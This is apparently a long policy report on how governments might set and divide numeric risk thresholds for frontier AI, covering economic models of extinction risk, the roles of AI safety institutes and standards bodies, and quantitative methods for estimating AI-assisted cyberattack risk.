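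A citizens' assembly would be best suited to the value judgements, such as whether one disaster with 1,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, how much future generations count, and whether benefits to users can justify risks to people who never use AI. Officials could then turn its answers into probabilities. But the organisers choose the experts and the examples, and an assembly in one country can't represent people elsewhere who would bear the same risk.

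Expert panels can check that a proposed limit is coherent and that somebody could estimate the risk. Respondents in the 2024 expert survey preferred them to any single institution. But experts in AI may not share the public's attitude to risk. A government could have an assembly choose the principles, a panel work out the consequences, and ministers or legislators make the final decision.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

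A government could use cost-benefit analysis to try to calculate the acceptable risk from what people gain and lose. This often starts with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to avoid small risks. If a typical person would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, 100,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

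Applied mechanically, this method gives very loose limits. A disaster that killed 1,000 people would count as a $10 billion cost, so an industry with yearly benefits above that could cause one every year and still pass the test. Few people would accept this, so the method needs some extra weight for large disasters. It is especially doubtful for extinction, because nobody has ever bought or sold that risk.

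In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; later version in *American Economic Review: Insights*), the Stanford economist Jones builds a model specifically for extinction. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a probability δ of ending humanity for each year of use. Society decides once how many years, T, to use it. Consumption per person then rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever.

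Using the AI for one more year is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Jones's rule is to stop when

v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

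How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent with a parameter γ. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the previous one, and with γ = 3, a quarter as much. For γ = 2 the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. It is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. At 10% growth that takes 4.5 years, and 4.5 years at 1% give a total extinction risk of about 4%. The other cases work the same way:

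| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Accepted extinction risk, at 1% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% | 0 |

The last column is zero because at a risk of 2% a year g/δ is only 5, below the present value of 6, so society should never switch the AI on. In general, society should start only if the yearly risk is less than a sixth of the extra growth, or about 1.7% a year for 10% growth.

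The model is very sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check well. Changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the accepted risk from a third to 4%, and doubling the yearly risk cuts it to zero. Jones writes that the two risk rates are "completely made up" and that the aim is to show which forces matter, not to give an exact answer.

The acceptable risk also depends on wealth, and richer people would accept less. If γ is 2, somebody who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Somebody who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their consumption, and would accept less than 0.8%. A government that used its average citizen's income would therefore set a limit too strict for its poorest citizens and too loose for its richest. Using the world average would give a looser limit than using the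 American one.

Even the strictest positive result in the table, 2%, is far looser than the limits borrowed from nuclear power. One reason is that Jones assumes very large benefits that last forever. The number of people and the weight given to the future cancel out of the rule because future generations appear on both sides. Extinction would prevent their lives, but growth would make them richer. But in Kent's calculation, counting future people makes the limit far stricter because the collider offered them no such benefit. So a government that wants to count future generations also has to decide whether AI's benefits would reach them.

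Jones finds an important exception to the cautious results for γ of 2 or more. If AI also leads to medical advances that reduce deaths, society should accept more risk, because lives saved don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

Critics have mostly extended the model instead of rejecting it. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds economic growth of 2% a year without AI. This makes the gamble less attractive, because society gives up less by refusing it. In the case that changed most, the best length of time to use AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another it fell to zero. Most other cases changed only modestly.

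Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The added safety outweighed the delay in growth only if the value of extra consumption fell slowly as consumption rose, and either the planner cared a lot about the future or the pause achieved the larger reduction. Houlden warns against taking these results literally.

A more basic objection is that no real decision-maker is in the position the model assumes. *modifying jones ai dilemma model*, another reworking, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which its author calls "a big if", and that a planner makes it by adding up everyone's wellbeing. Such a planner may impose a 4% chance of death on people who would refuse it, as long as others gain enough. A government that thinks people have a right not to bear such risks would have to cap the risk, whatever the model's result.

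Jones's model is therefore a poor source for a threshold but useful for testing arguments about one. Someone who says AI's economic benefits justify a 10% risk of extinction has to claim either that growth will be extraordinary or that people who are already rich would gain a great deal from becoming much richer.

### Dividing the limit among developers

Caputo and colleagues are right that society bears the combined risk from all companies, so a national limit has to be divided among them. If five developers equally share the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) per year for disasters that kill 1,000 people or more, each gets 2 in 100,000 per year. If each makes four major releases a year, each release gets 5 in a million (5 × 10⁻⁶).

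This assumes that the models' risks add up. Where they overlap, the division is stricter than necessary.

If a sixth developer enters, the number of releases rises to 24 and each release's share of the limit falls to about 4.2 in a million. Keeping the old share would put the national total 20% over the limit. Cutting everyone's share is fair in principle, but some companies may already have released models that used their full old share. The government could make the newcomer wait until the next year, or keep part of the limit in reserve. It could also let companies trade shares, as some countries do with pollution permits. Trading would let a newcomer in without raising the total, but established companies could refuse to sell, and a company could profit by underestimating its own risk and selling the difference.

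If the limit applies to each release with no cap per developer, equal division also gives companies an incentive to split one model into two, which doubles their allowance. A limit on each developer's total avoids this and rewards companies that release fewer, safer models.

The arithmetic changes again if risk continues after release. The first calculation counts only the models released in one year. If every model stays in use for three years, 60 models are in use at any time, and at 5 in a million each they add up to 3 in 10,000, three times the limit:

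| Situation | Models in use | Share per model, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, models last one year | 20 | 5 in a million |
| Six developers, models last one year | 24 | 4.2 in a million |
| Five developers, models last three years | 60 | 1.7 in a million |
| Six developers, models last three years | 72 | 1.4 in a million |

Downloadable models are the difficult case, because nobody can retire them. If their risk never fell, no fixed share would be small enough in the long run. The risk probably does fall, as defences improve and attackers move on to newer models. If it halved every year, the total from all past releases would level off at twice one year's new risk, so a share of 2.5 in a million would be small enough. But a model can also become more dangerous after release, when people find better ways to use it or to get around its safeguards.

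If a government divided its national limit only among releases, it would miss dangers that arise before release. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of using a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far its capabilities advance. A company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally would take up none of the limit. The government would therefore need to set part of the limit aside for training and internal use.

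Gan also discusses a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, which the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives as an example. A company at that cap would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. Five such companies would together have about a 45% chance if their risks were independent. A cap on each company does little to limit a country's total risk unless the government also limits the number of companies.

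### Tiers and review dates

A single threshold would allow a model with an estimated risk of 4.9 in a million and block one at 5.1 in a million, although no method of estimating AI risk could tell them apart. Several thresholds make the consequences less abrupt. Caputo and colleagues imagine four tiers, from "acceptable" to "unacceptable", with safety buffers to keep borderline models out of too low a tier. They would make the buffers larger where measurement is worse and where the risk is higher.

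For the share of 5 in a million, a government might prohibit any release above that level, require all reasonably practicable safeguards between 0.05 and 5 in a million, and require only routine monitoring below 0.05 in a million. In the middle tier, companies could choose the safeguards that reduce risk most cheaply. Caputo and colleagues also discuss mandating some measures regardless of cost, such as protecting model weights from theft, and they think this may work better while the science is immature. Extra tiers add boundaries to argue over. They make most sense if the lower tiers trigger modest responses, such as a report to the regulator or further tests, so that a wrong classification does little damage.

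Officials should re-estimate a model's risk when circumstances change, for example when a skilled terrorist group appears or somebody finds a new way around the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues want these re-estimates to continue after release. The limit itself should change for other reasons, such as better evidence about AI's benefits or a change in what the public accepts. If officials can loosen the limit whenever a model is about to exceed it, it will not restrain anyone. Fixed review dates, perhaps every two years, would help, and so would a rule that a looser limit applies only to models whose training starts after the review.

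### Other countries and international agreement

Suppose another country sets no limit, and its models create a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that could strike anywhere. The country with the limit of 1 in 10,000 would then face a total yearly risk of 11 in 10,000. Even if it banned frontier AI, it would remove only about 9% of that risk. If the ban drove enough business abroad to raise the foreign risk by a tenth, the total would not fall at all.

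A national limit still prevents domestic disasters, and a government can apply it to any foreign model sold in its market. But the risk from abroad weakens the case for one country adopting a very strict limit alone.

Rivalry also limits how long a country can wait for safety to improve. Gan models a developer that must keep its risk close to 1% a month and can delay its progress by no more than a year. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need roughly that long to catch up if the leader stopped. Without protection, the final model's risk is about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the developer devoted all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17 months to bring the risk down. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so the developer has 30 months in total with the extra year.

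A government can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody knows how productive it is, and the scenario's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The figures are less reliable than the general point, which is that a government may be unable to meet both a maximum risk and a maximum delay. It should decide in advance which limit it would relax.

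An international agreement would allow longer delays, since a rival bound by the same rules would not catch up during a pause. Countries could agree on a worldwide total for risk and divide it, but they would argue about the shares. Dividing by population would favour India and China, and dividing by existing AI activity would favour the United States. A common limit for each model would avoid that dispute, but worldwide risk would grow with the number of models.

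Countries may also accept different levels of harm, as Raman and colleagues expect. For harms that stay within a country, each government could set its own stricter limit. For a pandemic or a loss of control, different national limits make little sense, because the loosest limit would expose everyone. Governments that can't yet agree on a number could start by agreeing on the severity scale, the baseline and the method of adding up risks, so their limits would at least be comparable.

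## What would AI safety institutes and standards bodies do?

Once a government sets a numeric risk threshold, developers need to know which abilities would push a model over it, and officials need people who can test for those abilities and judge a company's risk estimate. Researchers mostly propose giving this work to AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks, and to standards bodies, which write the technical documents that companies and regulators use as common rules. No institute or standards body appears to have a mandate to decide how much risk from frontier AI society should accept, and most institutes can test a model only if its developer agrees.

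### Who would do which task

No single proposal covers all the work, but together they divide it roughly like this:

| Task | Who would do it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the acceptable level | Governments, after consulting the public and mixed panels | People at risk can hold them to account |
| Turning it into capability thresholds | A public agency or an industry body | Every developer should face the same threshold |
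| Building risk models | Companies and governments together | Companies know their models, and governments know the attackers |
| Testing models | Companies first, then safety institutes | Institutes do not profit from a release |
| Checking companies' estimates | Safety institutes, sector regulators or independent evaluators | Companies have a motive to estimate low |
| Updating | Unclear | Few proposals assign this task |

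Raman and colleagues give the clearest account of the first and fifth tasks. They want states to decide how severe each type of harm is and how much of it to tolerate. Developers would then bear the burden of showing in advance, through a safety case, that a model stays within those limits, and safety institutes and sector regulators would check their claims. They also cite a 2024 survey by Uuk and others, in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risks. A third party could be a regulator, an institute or a private auditor, so the survey is better evidence for taking the choice away from companies than for giving it to any particular body.

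The second task needs a common body because companies could derive different capability thresholds from the same risk threshold. Under the same limit on biological attacks, a company that assumes one group of attackers a year can let its model give ten times as much help as a company that assumes ten. Both companies would be following the rule, though neither is in a good position to know how many groups there are.

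Raman and colleagues suggest placing capability thresholds well before the dangerous point. If self-replication is a red line, for example, the threshold belongs several levels earlier. But it should not be so low that any detectable improvement crosses it, such as a 10% gain in the accuracy of a model's answers. They would also consider drawing a firm line earlier for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because physical defences usually take longer to build than software patches.

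For the third task, Koessler and colleagues pointed out that companies and governments each have only part of the necessary information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) similarly argues that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. An intelligence service could give a developer its estimate of the number of attackers without sharing the evidence for it, but the developer would have to trust the estimate.

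Tests also need to measure the kind of risk the threshold covers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes evaluations in which the UK's institute gave models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking requests. That was a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but it is less informative about the risk from ordinary customers. If the threshold applies to risk after safeguards, the institute has to test the safeguards too.

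Audits can easily end up checking something other than whether a model meets the risk threshold. In the White House accord of September 2026, companies agreed to work with independent auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, these auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A model could do what its designers intended and still carry more risk than the public would accept.

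Updating depends on reports of what has gone wrong, and those reports are incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues note that many databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, so they may be skewed towards the incidents that attract the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted developers to alert the authorities whenever a risk reached a set threshold. At the time, Anthropic's policy mentioned contacting governments only if a bad actor was scaling up AI dangerously fast. Regular alerts would give an institute a reason to re-examine its risk models before an accident happened.

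### What the institutes can do now

The UK founded the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Under its founding paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Companies share information with it voluntarily. In early 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the OECD, it now also works on AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI, and it tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release.

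Some of AISI's research would help a regulator apply a risk threshold. In October 2026, it reported that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of openly available biological models is effective, but that the protection may not last if somebody trains the model further. A regulator could use such a result to decide how far a company may lower its risk estimate because of that safeguard.

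The US counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The current name uses "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISSI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its main jobs include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing rival countries' systems.

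These evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A risk threshold for loss of control would fit this mandate badly, because nobody can demonstrate such a catastrophe in advance. The mandate also does not mention acceptable levels of risk. Describing the centre's role in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

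The centre has access to the leading models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials can test models before and after public release. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST expected the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements". The agreements apparently let the company decide what to do if officials find something alarming.

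The EU AI Office has stronger powers behind it, because the European Commission can now demand access to models and recall them.

The institutes also work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The OECD says the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore modelled their institutes on the UK's. According to NIST, the network has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI. In April 2026 the UK promised to publish best practice on evaluation at the network's July meeting, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports.

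The network has no power over companies, and its new name suggests that it will concentrate on measurement. Its work could still be useful for risk thresholds. If two countries adopted the same limit but tested models differently, one might approve a model that the other blocked, and neither could tell whether they disagreed about the danger or only about the test.

### Access that others can withdraw

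On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, published a report on the UK's AISI. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group considered AISI's technical capacity world-class, but found that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had little connection to any regulator that could act. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an opinion post by oliritchie, likewise argues that if AISI found a serious risk, it could advise the developer to reduce it but could not make the developer do so. As of August 2026, Britain had not announced mandatory testing before release.

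Voluntary access lets an institute start work without waiting for a law, and a company may be franker with a partner than with an authority that could block its product. But a company that can withdraw access can also decide which version the testers see and how long they have, and an institute that will need access to the next model has a reason to word its findings gently. These sources contain no evidence that AISI has done this, and it has published findings about dangerous abilities, including Claude Mythos's skill at exploiting security weaknesses. The incentive to soften findings matters more if an institute's estimate decides whether a product can go on sale, because a company then has much more to lose by cooperating.

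Another country's government can also cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to the University of Surrey, the company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the justification as partly a disagreement over a security flaw that adversaries might exploit.

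A month later, Oxford researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee thought the country "may not be able to count even on its allies". A British law requiring developers to submit their models would be of limited use if the US government forbade them to comply. The UK could ban a model that its institute had not tested, but an attacker elsewhere could still use it against people in Britain.

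CAISSI may have the opposite problem of being too close to its own government. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported on 8 November 2026 that officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its annual budget of $10 million was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

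Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought working closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The centre still does some public work, and on 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, which appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a model gives people compared with what they could do without it. Marginal risk depends heavily on uplift, so an agreed way of measuring it would remove one source of disagreement, whoever set the limit.

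### Standards that leave the level open

NIST also wrote the main voluntary guide to AI risk in the United States, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, so organisations that follow it set and document their own. This is reasonable for a guide that has to serve both hospital scheduling and bank fraud screening, but less so for a developer whose mistakes could kill thousands of people, since that developer can meet the requirement with any tolerance it likes. NIST has also published a profile for generative AI, but the wider framework depends heavily on knowing how and where people will use a system, which the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know in much detail.

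The international standards have a similar gap. Ziosi and colleagues identify two 2023 AI standards as the most relevant: ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI activities. Committees developed them largely with narrow AI systems in mind. Ziosi and colleagues warn that some emerging safety practices for frontier AI do not fully fit established risk management and may even undermine it.

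Part of the difficulty is that ISO 31000, the general standard that Campos used to criticise company policies, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, on an organisation's objectives. A related standard, IEC 31010, includes a technique called risk bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. By that measure, a company worth $1 trillion could easily bear a $10 billion compensation bill for a fatal accident, and the deaths would affect the calculation only through that bill.

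Another document, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, as most of the literature on risk thresholds does. Ziosi and colleagues give it priority for frontier AI. It would be a much better basis for a standard on risk thresholds, but a committee would still have to get the number from another source.

Standards bodies could choose a shared baseline for marginal risk, which AI developers lack. European transport regulation uses a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system must be, overall, at least as good as the existing state of the art. Standards bodies should not simply copy GAMAB for AI, because each new model joins the state of the art, and a requirement to be no worse than existing models would still let total risk grow as the number of models increased.

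European standards could carry legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, have been drafting standards for the AI Act's high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Once the EU formally adopts a standard under the Act, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Act also allows for such standards on general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice serves until they exist. If a committee put a maximum probability of catastrophe into one of these standards, companies would have a strong legal reason to meet it, even if no parliament had debated the number.

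Standards committees don't represent the public, because they depend heavily on experts whose employers pay for their time. A large developer can send staff to years of meetings much more easily than a charity or a university can. Industry participation is useful, since a standard written without engineers might require tests that nobody can run. The danger is that the companies that know the most about the tests also influence which results count as acceptable.

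Government delegations have their own interests. According to NIST's page, CAISSI's job is to defend US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to work with NIST to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. An American delegation with those instructions would probably resist a strict worldwide limit that applied to American models.

### Proposals for a common threshold

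Anderson-Samways and colleagues named the UK's science and technology department, NIST, and the Frontier Model Forum as candidates for standardising how developers' policies apply risk thresholds. The Forum knows the companies' tests and could probably agree on a standard fastest, but its members would be setting their own limit, and it could not bind a developer that left. It did not claim the role in its 2025 brief. NIST has the technical staff, but its mandate on AI is now to help industry write voluntary standards. The UK department could ask Parliament for binding powers, but these would reach foreign developers only through their access to the British market. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also wanted outsiders to examine each company's testing methods as well as its results, because a low score on a poor test is weak evidence that the risk is low.

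In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues matched each unsolved problem in frontier AI risk management to the people best placed to work on it. For defining acceptable risk in a way that relates to actual harm, they named developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public. They did not name regulators, though they did for several other problems, such as deciding who is responsible for what when one company builds on another's model. This is partly because their paper is about what organisations should do to manage risk. But a government that followed the list literally would leave a highly political decision to companies and technical committees.

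Proposals from later in 2026 rely more on legal authority. The regulator proposed by the Ada Lovelace Institute could set conditions on releases, and Amodei's second essay proposes that a qualified agency choose capability thresholds. Neither proposal specifies who would tell the agency how much risk those thresholds should allow.

### Can one body estimate the risk and another choose the limit?

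Many proposals assume that technical bodies can estimate the risk while elected ones decide how much is acceptable. There are strong reasons for this division. Voters can remove a minister, but not a statistician, for accepting too much risk. Experts who don't make the decision have less reason to bias their estimates, because they do not have to defend it. If the division is visible, an inquiry after a disaster can also more easily determine whether the estimate was wrong or the country had knowingly accepted the risk.

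The objection is that estimating a risk already involves deciding how cautious to be. Suppose ministers allow each release to add at most 5 in a million to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. An institute then has to estimate three quantities for a new model:

| Quantity | Middle estimate | More cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting an attack each year | 10 | 20 |
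| Share of them that get past the safeguards | 10% | 20% |
| Added chance of success for each such group | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| Added yearly risk | 1 in a million | 12 in a million |

The model passes easily with the middle estimates and fails with the cautious ones, although no single estimate differs by more than a factor of three. Whether it passes therefore depends on how cautious the analysts are, even though ministers set the limit.

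Raman and colleagues favour dividing the work, but some of their observations support this objection. They describe risk estimates as subjective and dependent on who makes them and on cultural ideas of risk, and observe that capability tests can contain hidden judgements about tolerable risk. They also warn that relying only on probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the separate failures that lead to an accident, may focus attention on the dangers that have meaningful probabilities. The analysts' choice of which dangers to include matters as well, because leaving a danger out of the total has the same effect as estimating its probability at zero.

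Ministers could address some of this by deciding in advance which estimate counts, such as the upper end of the range. This would return the largest judgement to them, but an assessment contains dozens of smaller ones, and ministers won't decide details such as how many biology students make a fair sample of would-be attackers. The institute would therefore need general instructions on how cautious to be, and it would have to publish its assumptions so that others could redo the calculation with different ones.

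Other industries do not strictly separate setting the number from judging whether it has been met. The FAA publishes the one-in-a-billion figure and also judges whether a manufacturer's analysis is good enough. The NRC set its own safety goals. In both cases elected politicians gave the agency a general mandate and let it choose the number, so requiring a legislature to choose the number for AI would be stricter than usual practice. That may still be justified, because whoever sets the AI number would be deciding how much risk to impose on the entire world's population, which an aviation authority does not do.

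The reorganisation of CAISSI shows the drawback of putting all these overlapping jobs under elected control, though that might seem the simplest arrangement. A White House that wanted a popular model on the market could defend a looser limit in public, or it could quietly encourage a lower risk estimate, which would attract much less attention. Outsiders could detect that pressure only if CAISSI published its estimates and the assumptions behind them. Its decision to stop publishing safety research may therefore matter more than which office its officials report to.

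## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

Researchers can estimate some AI risks numerically, and a few teams have tried since 2025. Estimates of AI-assisted cybercrime can start from existing crimes, but estimates of the chance that an AI system escapes human control have to start mostly from opinion. Nobody has been able to check an estimate of an AI catastrophe against events, because no such catastrophe has happened.

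### From a scenario to a number

In most methods, analysts choose a scenario, such as one type of attacker going after one type of target. They then split it into stages, assign a probability to each stage and combine the probabilities.

Estimates of the risk rely on tests of AI models, records of past incidents and expert judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 specialists, finds weaknesses in all three. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not how likely anyone is to succeed with it in practice. Incident records often lack detail, and sources differ widely on how much damage an incident did. Few experts know both AI and the danger in question, and experts struggle to give informed answers without the other two kinds of evidence.

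Suppose analysts want to know how likely criminals are to cut off a region's electricity for several weeks. The attackers have to break into the power company, reach the systems that control the grid, stay undetected, and do damage that takes weeks to repair. The analysts can estimate the probability of completing each stage, given that the attackers have completed the earlier ones, and multiply the results. If attackers have two ways to complete a stage, the analysts need the chance that at least one works. For example, if a fake email works 12% of the time, an unpatched security flaw works 9% of the time, and the two are independent, that chance is 12% + 9% − (12% × 9%), or about 20%.

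All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of breaking in | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of reaching the control systems | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of staying undetected | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of causing weeks of damage | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Expected successful attacks per year | 1 in 12,800 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 12.5 |

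Each input is uncertain by a factor of two either way, which would be very precise for an estimate about a criminal trade. If all five errors are in the same direction, the result could be 32 times too high or too low, because five doublings multiply to 32. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the likely range shrinks to a factor of about 4.7 either way, or roughly 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 85. Analysts usually find the spread with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

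The assumption that inputs are independent therefore matters a great deal. Most current models make this assumption, but it is rarely justified, according to the workshop report. An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so an analyst who underestimates one ability is likely to underestimate the other. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten inputs has 45, so adding detail can make a model less reliable.

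To add AI to the example, suppose a new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of breaking in by half, which triples the risk. Its marginal risk is then twice the baseline, or 1 in 200 per year using the middle column, 1 in 6,400 using the low column, and about 1 in 6 using the high column. This uncertainty comes from the baseline, so knowing exactly how much the AI helps would not remove it.

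### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state groups. The largest group of co-authors comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit that Campos founded. Each model estimates the expected damage per year in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The models split the chance of success into up to 14 steps, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics.

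To bring AI into the calculation, the team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they asked what the inputs would be if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI that could solve it. They calculated the risk for the best AI of October 2025 and for a future AI that could solve even the hardest tasks.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons. The experts gave their answers, discussed them in an online workshop, and answered again. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible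 values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time raised the expected damage compared with no AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Expected damage was higher still with the future AI. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and espionage by top state groups, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI of the time. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the result. For quantities such as damage, the team calculated the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the most likely damage is $2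 million and the range is $1 million to $30 million, the average is $6.5 million. Narrowing the range to $1 million to $3 million cuts the average to $2 million, although the most likely value is the same. The apparent benefit of AI to defenders may therefore be partly an artefact.

In the ransom scenario, the probabilities given by human and simulated experts differed by 6% on average. For quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts sometimes gave figures as much as 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences made the estimated increase in total risk more than ten times larger for the human experts in some cases. The human experts were also sometimes inconsistent. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The human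 experts disagreed more about quantities as the tests got harder, so their estimates are least certain for the future models a regulator would most want to know about.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The results would not be directly comparable with most risk thresholds, because the models assume that attackers have got past any safeguards, while a threshold usually limits the risk that remains after safeguards. The models also estimate average damage, which can be the same for frequent small attacks and a rare disaster. The team suggests modelling extreme outcomes separately in future.

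The team's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), starts with cyberattacks because AI already increases that risk and the damage is relatively easy to quantify. The team aims eventually to cover the other main dangers in the EU's Code of Practice, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

### Bayesian networks and risk bands

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed estimating cyber risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that feed into it. A network can include defences as well as attacks, and analysts can update it when new evidence arrives.

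Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a model gives phishers serious help. They run a test that a helpful model would pass 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is helpful rises to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. The network then updates every variable that depends on that probability, including the probability that the risk exceeds a threshold.

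The paper applies this approach to AI-assisted phishing, breaking the risk into measurable variables, but it does not propose a definitive threshold. Networks quickly become unwieldy because a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities, many of which experts would have to supply. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond.

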